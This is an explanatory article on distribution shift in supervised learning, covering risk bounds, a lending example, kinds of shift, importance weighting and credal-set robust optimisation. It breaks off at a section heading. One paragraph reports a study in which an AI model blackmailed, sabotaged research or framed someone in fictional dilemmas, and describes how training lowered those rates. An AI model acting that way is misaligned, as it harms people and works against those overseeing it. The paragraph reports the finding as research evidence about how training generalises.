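# Representing distribution shift and adversarial change in robust supervised learning

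## The single distribution that supervised learning assumes

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning that fits a prediction rule to examples with known answers, then applies it to cases whose answers are not yet known. A bank might fit such a rule to its past loans, where it knows who repaid, and use it on new applicants. The standard theory treats the past loans and the new applicants as draws from one probability distribution. In practice they often follow different distributions, a problem called distribution shift. The shift can arise on its own, through an adversary, or through the use of the model itself. Robust supervised learning is the attempt to fit models that stay accurate under such shifts, and it replaces the single distribution with a set of plausible ones.

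### Loss, risk and the training average

A case consists of an input $X$ and a label $Y$. For a loan, $X$ holds what the bank has on file about the applicant (income, debts, length of employment) and $Y$ records whether the applicant repaid. A model is a function $h$ that returns a prediction $h(X)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad each mistake is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. In practice, mistakes are rarely equally bad. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a missed fire costs the whole house and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for calling the fire brigade. A lender faces a similar imbalance between a default and a lost customer. The choice of loss hardly matters for the argument about distributions,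 and the zero-one loss keeps the arithmetic short.

The risk of a model is its average loss under a stated probability distribution $P$:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big].$$

With the zero-one loss, this is just the probability of a wrong prediction. A learner would like the model with the lowest risk but cannot compute any model's risk, because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody knows $P$. All the learner has is a sample of $n$ cases. The obvious substitute is the average loss on that sample,

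$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(X_i),Y_i),$$

and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the rule of choosing the model for which this average is lowest.

How good the substitute is depends on where the sample came from. According to Seldin, the theory and most supervised algorithms in use assume that the training cases are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d.") and that new cases come from the same distribution. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates i.i.d. sampling with a pollster who repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from the whole electorate. "Identically distributed" also means that the thing under study doesn't change while the data are being collected. Photographs of cars taken over a few months would meet this condition, according to *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), but photographs from the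 last few decades would not, because cars have changed.

The training distribution, $P$, produced the training data. The deployment distribution, $Q$, produces the cases the model is used on. The standard assumption is that $Q = P$.

### Where the guarantee uses the assumption

The usual guarantee is proved in two steps. The first step is for a single model $h$, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its losses on the $n$ training cases are independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean $R_P(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities is far from its mean. Here, the probability that the training average is below the risk by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

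ERM, however, chooses its model after looking at the data, and so it tends to pick one that got lucky on them. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each: the more poor archers turn up, the likelier it is that one of them hits the bull's-eye by accident. The repair is crude but effective. If there are $M$ candidate models, the chance that the data flatter at least one of them by $\varepsilon$ is at most $M$ times the chance for a single model. Set $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, solve for $\varepsilon$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

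$$R_P(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln (M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Since the inequality holds for all candidates at once, it holds for the one that ERM picks. Searching among many models turns out to be cheap. With 10,000 past loans and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin on the right is about 0.012 for a single model and 0.022 for a thousand. (For infinite families of models, the theory replaces $M$ with a count of the different ways in which the family can label a finite sample.)

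Independence justifies the use of Hoeffding's inequality. If the 10,000 records were copies of one loan, they would carry the information of one loan, and the margin of 0.012 would not be valid. The derivation concerns only $R_P$, so it does not use the assumption that $Q = P$. That assumption matters when somebody reads $R_P(h)$ as the error rate to expect on future applicants. If those applicants come from some other $Q$, the inequality is still correct, but the lender now cares about $R_Q(h)$, which the inequality does not bound.

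### A lender with two models

For example, a lender is choosing between two models that predict whether an applicant will repay. The applicants fall into three groups, and an error is a wrong prediction.

| Group of applicants | Share in the training data | Share after the change | Error rate of Model 1 | Error rate of Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
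| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

On the training mix, the risk of Model 1 is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.23$. Model 2 has an error rate of 0.25 in every group, so its risk is 0.25 whatever the mix. Model 1 therefore has the lower risk, and ERM will select it given enough data. The training averages can come out in the wrong order only if at least one of them is off by 0.01 or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 5% once the lender has about 18,500 past loans.

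Now suppose the third group's share doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the first group's share falls by the same amount, and applicants within each group behave exactly as before. Model 1's risk becomes $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.30$, against 0.25 for Model 2, so Model 2 now has the lower risk. A smaller shift would also reverse the ranking. Each percentage point of applicants that moves from the first group to the third adds 0.007 to Model 1's risk, so the two models have equal risk when the third group's share reaches about 0.129.

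The lender could not have discovered the problem by collecting more data of the same kind. A million more loans from the old mix would only have made the choice of Model 1 more certain. The usual check, a held-out test set, would not have revealed the problem either. As *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes, the test cases also come from the training distribution. Model 1 scores 0.23 on such a test and looks like the better choice.

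Testing on loans from a later period than the training data is a partial remedy, because it can only reveal changes that have already happened. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other US regulators, mentions this "out-of-time" testing as one way to check a bank's model, and recommends watching for changes in clients, products and market conditions once the model is running.

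### What can still be proved when the distributions differ

Without some assumption about how training and deployment data relate, "we would be dead in the water", in the words of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Theorists have therefore looked for weaker assumptions than equality. The best-known results come from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one distribution in order to work on another. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, for yes-or-no labels that the input settles completely:

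$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + 2\,d(P_X, Q_X) + \Delta.$$

Here $d(P_X,Q_X)$ is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The last term, $\Delta$, measures how much the rule linking inputs to labels differs between training and deployment.

In the loan example, suppose that an applicant's file shows which group the applicant belongs to and determines whether the applicant will repay. The largest gap is for the third group, 0.2 against 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. The labelling rule has not changed, so $\Delta$ is zero. The theorem then bounds the new risk by $0.23 + 0.2 = 0.43$ for Model 1 and by $0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45$ for Model 2. Both bounds hold, since the actual risks are 0.30 and 0.25, but they rank the models in the wrong order. The distance and $\Delta$ do not depend on $h$, so the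 theorem adds the same penalty to every model. A learner who minimises the right-hand side therefore ends up doing ERM, and the bound gives the lender no further help in choosing a model.

Later bounds measure the distance in ways better suited to the family of models being used. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that they contain much the same terms: the risk on the training distribution, a divergence between the two input distributions, and a measure of how well any one model could do on both distributions at once. If no model does well on both, a model that does well on one will do poorly on the other, however close the inputs are. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that the distances are also hard to estimate, since each is a maximum over a very large collection of events or pairs of models. A lender who has not yet seen the new applicants has no data from which to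 estimate them.

### Three ways the assumption fails

The deployment data may differ simply because they come from another place or a later time. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) applied a 2006 mortgage model to loans from 2010, after the financial crisis had led banks to tighten their rules and turn away risky applicants. For borrowers with credit scores below 706, the old model predicted a default rate of 2.4%, and the actual rate was 2.77%. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used a data set of 1.35 million loans to compare a model trained only on loans made before 2010 with one retrained every year. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as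 riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 2010–2018, the old model averaged 0.608 and the retrained one 0.661. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the amount of training data rather than change over time, since the comparison did not hold the size of the training set fixed.

People may also change the data on purpose. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters, so tomorrow's spam may not resemble yesterday's. Borrowers can do something similar. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), which reports fieldwork on digital lending in Nairobi, includes an interview with a data scientist at a large bank whose model raised the credit limits of customers who used their accounts often. Customers who worked this out could raise their limits by moving money around, and the bank responded by capping how far such activity could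 lift a limit.

Finally, a model's predictions can alter what they predict. Seldin points out that if a network operator forecasts congestion on a link and reroutes traffic in response, the rerouting invalidates the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates such changes from those with an outside cause, like the ageing of a hospital's patients. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, observe that when predictions cause the shift, the deployment distribution is not determined until someone chooses a model, so nobody can sample from it beforehand.

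### From one distribution to a set

If $Q = P$ is too strong an assumption, dropping it altogether is no better. Kirev and colleagues show that learning from the training data alone is impossible when the deployment distribution can be anything. In the worst case, an unrestricted $Q$ can put all its weight on a single kind of case that the model gets wrong, so any model that can be wrong at all has a risk of 1. The training data then provide no basis for choosing among such models.

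A common approach is to specify a set of distributions that could plausibly arise in deployment and judge each model by its risk across the whole set, usually by the highest risk. Statisticians who work with imprecise probabilities call this a credal set, and the literature on distributionally robust optimisation calls it an ambiguity set. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) builds such a set from several training sets, each with its own distribution, and assumes that it contains the distribution behind the next batch of data. The paper derives bounds on a model's risk on that batch, which include the classical guarantees as special cases.

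The highest risk over a set of distributions can rise by different amounts for different models, unlike the penalty in Ben-David's theorem, so it can change which model is chosen. Suppose the lender expects the third group's share to be between 0.1 and 0.2, with any increase matched by an equal fall in the first group's share. Across these mixes, Model 1's risk ranges from 0.23 to 0.30, while Model 2's stays at 0.25. A lender who minimizes the highest risk picks Model 2, which makes two more errors per hundred applicants than Model 1 if the mix doesn't change.

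## Kinds of difference between training and deployment data

The lender's trouble came from one particular kind of change: the mix of applicants moved, while each group went on repaying as before. If the groups had kept their shares and begun to repay differently, the lender would have needed other data to notice and another remedy. Researchers sort such changes by splitting the joint distribution of inputs and labels into two factors, which they can do in two ways:

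$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

The first product multiplies how common each kind of loan file is by the chance of repayment given that file. The second multiplies how common repayment and default are by how common each kind of file is among borrowers with that outcome. Both products describe the same distribution. Most names for shifts indicate which factor changes and which stays fixed.

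### Covariate shift and label shift

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The loan example is covariate shift if the file shows which group an applicant belongs to.

In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends this assumption where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have the disease, and 80% of patients with it and 10% of those without it cough. Among coughing patients, the share with the disease is $0.008/(0.008+0.099)$, or about 7.5%. If the outbreak raises the prevalence to 10%, the share becomes $0.08/(0.08+0.09)$, or about 47%.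 So label shift usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$, and a correction designed for covariate shift would not account for this change. However, $P(Y\mid X)$ can stay the same when the input completely determines the label. If every patient with a certain rash has the disease and nobody else does, the rash identifies the disease at any prevalence, and both assumptions can hold.

A clinic can correct for label shift without diagnosing a single new patient, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed. Take any existing classifier, even the crude rule "sick if coughing". It flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and under label shift those two rates don't change. If the new prevalence is $\pi$, the rule will flag a share $0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$ of all patients. A clinic where it now flags 17% can solve for $\pi = 0.10$ and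 use Bayes' rule to get the updated 47%. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate. With two labels, it only has to flag sick and healthy patients at different rates. (With more labels, the condition is that its confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each prediction for each true label, has an inverse.)

The method depends on the symptoms staying the same. If a new variant makes only 40% of its victims cough and the true prevalence is 10%, the rule flags 13% of patients, and the same equation gives an estimated prevalence of about 4%.

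### Conditional shift, subpopulation shift and selection bias

In the variant, both $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ change. Conditional shift means any change in $P(Y\mid X)$, whether or not the other factors change. For example, loan applicants in a recession default more often than applicants with the same files did a year earlier.

Conditional shift can also occur without anyone behaving differently. In subpopulation shift, the population consists of groups whose shares change while the distribution within each group stays the same. Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the labels. Whether a subpopulation shift counts as covariate shift depends on what the file contains. Suppose that among applicants with the same file, salaried workers default 5% of the time and seasonal workers 20%, but the file doesn't record employment type. If the mix changes from nine salaried workers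 for every seasonal one to equal numbers of each, the default rate for this file rises from 6.5% to 12.5%, which is a conditional shift in the bank's data. If the file included employment type, the same change would be a covariate shift, and a model that used employment type would have nothing to relearn.

Selection bias is different again, because the population may not have changed at all. The training data misrepresented it from the start. Let $s(x,y)$ be the probability that a case with input $x$ and label $y$ enters the training data, and let $\bar s$ be its average over the deployment distribution $Q$. Then

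$$P(x,y) = \frac{s(x,y)}{\bar s}\,Q(x,y).$$

If $s$ depends only on $x$, it cancels out of $P(Y\mid X)$ and the result is covariate shift. If it depends only on $y$, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, there is usually a conditional shift as well.

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. Suppose 20% of the applicants with a certain file would default, and a loan officer who meets them in person turns away half of the future defaulters and nobody else. The default rate among approved applicants is then $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%. A model trained on those loans will predict 11% for this file, but a bank that replaces the officer with the model will see 20% of these applicants default. Namkoong points out in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* that online platforms have a similar problem because they observe outcomes only for the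 items they recommend.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old loans still show how applicants with each kind of file repay. Only the proportions are wrong, and importance weighting corrects them. Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the frequency of input $x$ in training and deployment, and $r(x)$ for a model's average loss on cases with that input. Since $P(Y\mid X)$ hasn't changed, $r(x)$ is the same in both places, and

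$$R_Q(h) = \sum_x q(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The learner multiplies each training loss by its weight $w$ and minimises the weighted average. In the loan example, the weights are 5/6 for the first group, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. Model 1's weighted error rate on the old loans is then 0.30, which is its risk after the change, and the lender correctly picks Model 2. The lender needs the new applicants' files to work out the weights, but doesn't need to know which of them will repay.

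Real files have too many entries to tabulate $p$ and $q$, so the usual method is to pool equal numbers of old and new files and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives file $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of being new, the file's weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. For example, a file that is three times as likely to be new as old gets a weight of 3.

Large weights make the weighted average less precise, because a few cases then determine much of it. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of unweighted cases by dividing the number of weighted cases, $n$, by the average squared weight. In the loan example, the 10,000 old loans are equivalent to about 9,000 unweighted ones. If the third group had made up only 0.1% of the old loans, with the first group correspondingly larger, and had still grown to 20%, its ten loans would each get a weight of 200 and would together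 determine a fifth of the average. The 10,000 loans would then be equivalent to about 250 unweighted ones.

### Inputs that the training data never covered

If a group is missing from the training data, $p(x)$ is zero for its members and the weight is undefined. Say the new applicants include a fourth group that the bank never lent to before, and the four groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Using the weighted old loans, the first three groups contribute 0.22 to Model 1's risk and 0.225 to Model 2's. The fourth group could add between 0 and 0.1 to each, so Model 1's risk is between 0.22 and 0.32 and Model 2's is between 0.225 and 0.325. The old loans can't be used to narrow those ranges or determine which model is better.

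This is why importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in deployment must have some chance of occurring in training. Without overlap, the covariate-shift assumption does not help much either, because even if the rule linking files to repayment has not changed, nobody has observed what it was for the fourth group.

Namkoong distinguishes the two situations using a model that predicts employment from US census data. In one experiment, the training data over-represented people aged 25 or under. Much of the loss of accuracy on an evenly sampled population came from cases that the training data contained in the wrong proportions, so reweighting might help. In the other experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25. The loss then came from new kinds of people, and the remedy is to collect data on them.

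For a language model the input is a whole text, and few texts in use exactly repeat one from training, so coverage depends on how similar they are to the training texts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, in which the assistant behaved well, cut this to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of those to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the low test scores were evidence only about situations close to the ones in training. Training on a far smaller set of quite different conversations,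 in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

### Why training data cannot reveal a conditional shift

Importance weighting assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed, which no amount of training data can verify. Suppose the lender's applicants next year have the same mix of files as before. If they also repay at the same rates, Model 1 has a risk of 0.23 and is the better model. But if some people in the first group repay differently, so that Model 1's error rate there rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while Model 2's stays at 0.25, then Model 1's risk rises to 0.29 and Model 2 is better.

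The old loans and the new files are identical in both futures, so the classifier that tells old files from new ones can't distinguish the futures either. Any procedure that uses only this information must make the same choice in both futures, and that choice will be wrong in one of them. The lender needs either labels from the new applicants or an assumption that rules out one of the futures. Label shift is one such assumption. It allows $P(Y\mid X)$ to change, but only in ways that also change the distribution of the inputs.

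Labels can take years to arrive for a loan, but it may not take many of them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested how much 32 labelled cases from a new population can help. They had a language model turn census records into numerical representations, trained a small neural network on the representations from one US state, and adjusted it with 32 cases from another. In predicting who has public health insurance, this raised the score by 1.2 points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift. (The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each of the two labels. The experiment used another 32 labelled cases to choose the settings.)

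### Measuring which kind of shift does the damage

With labelled data from both places, it becomes possible to ask how much of a loss of accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. The difficulty is again overlap, since one can compare the old and new rules only for inputs that occur in both places. They therefore define a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, which is high where both $p$ and $q$ are high and low where either is low:

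$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss at input $x$ under the old and the new rule. The total change in risk is then

$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{old rule, training to shared inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{change of rule}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{new rule, shared to deployment inputs}}.$$

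Suppose the lender's third group doubles its share at the expense of the first, and Model 1's error rate in the first group also rises to 0.2. The model's risk rises by 12 points, from 0.23 to 0.35. In the shared distribution, the groups have shares of about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.14. Moving from the training mix to the shared mix adds 2.67 points, changing the rule adds 5.57, and moving on to the deployment mix adds 3.76. Conditional shift therefore accounts for about 46% of the increase.

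These numbers measure harm to one particular model, so they leave out even a large change in $P(Y\mid X)$ if it does not affect that model's errors. The split also depends on the definition of $S$, though Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable definitions led to similar conclusions. They suggest a different remedy for each part. Reweighting may help if the shared inputs were already hard for the model under the old rule. They suggest new labels or new features if the rule has changed, and more data on inputs that were rare or absent in training if the model does poorly on those.

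### How common conditional shift is in practice

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to WhyShift, a collection of prediction tasks built from US census data and records of taxi rides and road accidents. For each task they trained a model in one place or year and used it in another. They picked out seven pairs to illustrate the range:

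| Prediction | Trained on | Used on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to conditional shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address within a year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
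| Severity of a road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair by resampling people by age, because covariate shift did too little damage in the natural pairs to provide an example.

The headline figure is that, in 80% of 169 pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, the loss was mainly due to conditional shift, but the details in the paper don't quite match this. According to its appendix, 169 counts all the pairs, before any selection by size of loss (50 for each of three census tasks, 13 for accidents, 3 for taxis and 3 for changes over time). Among the pairs that did lose more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of it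 in 70.2%. On either count, most of the large losses were mainly due to conditional shift.

The pairs are also not all independent, because 150 of them come from only three training states, each paired with 50 others. Zeng and colleagues later largely addressed this problem by training in every state in turn. This gave 7,650 pairs on the same three census tasks, and they again found mainly conditional shifts. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the longer version of the original study, and its August 2025 revision covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It still reports that conditional shift is the most common kind, and that robust learning methods did no better than ordinary ones.

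All of this concerns tables of social, economic and traffic data. Liu and colleagues expect less conditional shift in images, because people assign the label by looking at the picture, so the input contains most of what determines it. A census record leaves out much of what determines its label. Even in tables, the amount of conditional shift depends on how the population is divided. On several popular benchmarks that split people by race and sex, a model trained on the largest group made only a few more errors on the smallest group than the best model for that group would have.

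The Puerto Rico case shows how much a missing input can reduce a model's accuracy in a new place. Liu and colleagues investigated why the California model was 10.3 points less accurate there than in California. To find where the rule had changed, they fitted one model to each place, weighted both towards the shared inputs, and looked for people on whom the two disagreed. These were largely college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Such jobs depend on communication, and people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers guessed that language might be the missing factor. The census survey had asked about English proficiency, but the dataset left it out. Adding it reduced the loss to 2.1 points.

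The mechanism is the same as with the seasonal workers. If $C$ is the missing feature, then

$$P(Y\mid X) = \sum_c P(Y\mid X, C=c)\,P(C=c\mid X),$$

and the left-hand side can change just because people with the same record now speak different languages. Namkoong gives a similar explanation for an employment model that was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. It did not use education.

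Finding the right feature took knowledge of both places and labelled data from Puerto Rico. The same English-language feature did not significantly improve the California model in South Dakota. Another option was to collect labels from the part of the population where the rule had changed. For five standard learning methods, 250 Puerto Rican cases from that group improved accuracy more than 250 chosen at random.

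Some of what WhyShift counts as conditional shift may be label shift. About 41% of the Californians in the income data earned more than $50,000, against 11% of the Puerto Ricans, and a method that compares $P(Y\mid X)$ will treat a change in base rates alone as conditional shift, as in the outbreak. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which covers 15 tasks in areas including finance, health care and education, found that the loss of accuracy was strongly related to how much the label frequencies had changed. The difference matters because a lender can correct for label shift using only unlabelled files. Cai and colleagues' method can test for label shift if $Y$ replaces $X$ in the decomposition. It then separates the loss in performance caused by new label frequencies from the loss caused by changes in what repayers and defaulters look like.

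## Credal sets and worst-case risk

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift need files from the new population, and detecting a conditional shift also requires labels. A lender who must choose a model before the new applicants arrive has neither, but may still be able to put limits on each group's share of applicants. For example, the lender might expect the first group to make up 50% to 70% of applicants, the second 20% to 40% and the third 5% to 20%, with no good reason to prefer particular values within those ranges.

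These limits define a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the decision-maker regards as possible. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. "Closed" means that it includes its own boundary, so the third group's share can be exactly 20%. Since the three shares must add up to one, the lender's set is a flat figure with six corners:

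| First group | Second group | Third group | Risk of Model 1 | Risk of Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.210 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.25 |

Model 1's risk ranges from 0.185 to 0.30 across the credal set, and Model 2's is 0.25 throughout. A lender who wants the lowest worst-case risk therefore picks Model 2.

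### Lower and upper expectations

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the credal set $\mathcal{C}$ gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}Q(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}Q(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A).$$

The lower and upper probabilities that an applicant belongs to the third group are 0.05 and 0.2. Unlike ordinary probabilities, lower probabilities need not add up. The lower probability is 0.5 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, but the lower probability of belonging to either one is 0.8 rather than 0.7, because the third group can never exceed 20%.

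Lower and upper expectations do the same for the average of any quantity $f$:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_Q[f],\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}_Q[f].$$

If $f$ is a model's loss, the upper expectation is the model's worst-case risk.

It was enough to check six corners because risk is linear in the distribution. For any two distributions and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

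$$R_{\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q}(h)=\lambda R_P(h)+(1-\lambda)R_Q(h)\le\max\{R_P(h),R_Q(h)\}.$$

A model's risk on a mixture of distributions can't exceed its highest risk on the distributions being mixed. Adding all possible mixtures to a set of distributions (taking its convex hull) therefore leaves every model's worst-case risk unchanged, so the worst-case rule still chooses the same model.

The lower and upper probabilities of a set of mixes do not always determine a model's highest risk over that set. Model 1 has error rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 in the three groups, so its error rate rises by 0.2 from the first group to the second and by 0.5 from the second to the third. The upper probability of being outside the first group is 0.5 and that of being in the third is 0.2. Weighting the two increases by these probabilities gives $0.1+0.2\times0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.30$, which is the correct highest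 risk. Now suppose the set contains only the mixes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and everything between them. The two upper probabilities are the same as before, so the calculation again gives 0.30, but Model 1's highest risk is 0.28 because no mix in the smaller set reaches both upper probabilities at once. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, prove that this kind of calculation, called a Choquet integral, never underestimates the highest risk.

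### The general problem and its origins

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the problem

$$\min_{h}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(h),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. ("sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the risks approach if none of them is highest.) When $\mathcal{U}$ is a credal set, the inner part is the upper expectation of the loss, an equivalence that Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, use to carry results from one field to the other. Ambiguity sets don't have to be convex, but since taking the convex hull is harmless here, the difference rarely matters.

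*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of the newsvendor problem, in which a vendor must order papers before knowing how many customers will come. The vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, so the ambiguity set contains every distribution with that mean and variance. If the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 20 and the vendor orders 100 papers, the average number of customers left without a paper is at most 10. It reaches 10 when demand is either 80 or 120, with equal probability. The vendor can calculate the worst-case average cost of each possible order and choose the order for which it is lowest.

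DRO is a compromise between two older methods. Stochastic programming minimises the average loss under one distribution, as ERM does. Robust optimisation minimises the loss in the single worst outcome, which would be useless to the lender because every model is wrong about somebody and so has a worst loss of 1. DRO computes the average loss under each distribution in a set and minimises the largest of these averages. A weakness of Scarf's kind of set is that very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Such a set can include a distribution in which demand is always either 80 or 120, which is hardly plausible for a vendor with years of sales records. Kuhn and colleagues describe how this weakness led researchers to use sets containing only distributions close to a nominal one, for various definitions of "close".

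### Why not a prior over the distributions?

A Bayesian lender, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would assign a probability to each of the six corners. If they are equally likely, Model 1's expected risk is the average of its six risks, 0.24. This is below 0.25, so the Bayesian picks Model 1.

By linearity, 0.24 is also Model 1's risk at the average of the six mixes. A lender with a prior over distributions therefore makes the same choice as one who is certain of their average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the general point that putting probabilities on the members of a credal set brings back the orthodox theory if someone decides using only the averaged probability.

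People don't always choose as if they had a single prior, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe a version of his example with two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people are indifferent between red and black in either urn but would rather bet on urn A. No prior over the contents of urn B accounts for this. Any prior gives some probability $b$ of drawing black and $1-b$ of drawing red, and preferring urn A for both colours would require both probabilities to be below one half, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

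A credal set can account for the preference for known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. If a person thinks that urn B might contain anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on either color from that urn has a lower expectation of $30, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence for ambiguity aversion from insurance, financial markets, brain imaging and rhesus monkeys, and present it as support for DRO. This support is weak because a widespread habit can still be a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ambiguity aversion is robust in many experiments but far from universal, and that some experiments suggest it is rarer than most researchers assume. Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a rival explanation, that people apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on an unknown urn may well have filled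 it.

### The argument for worst-case choice

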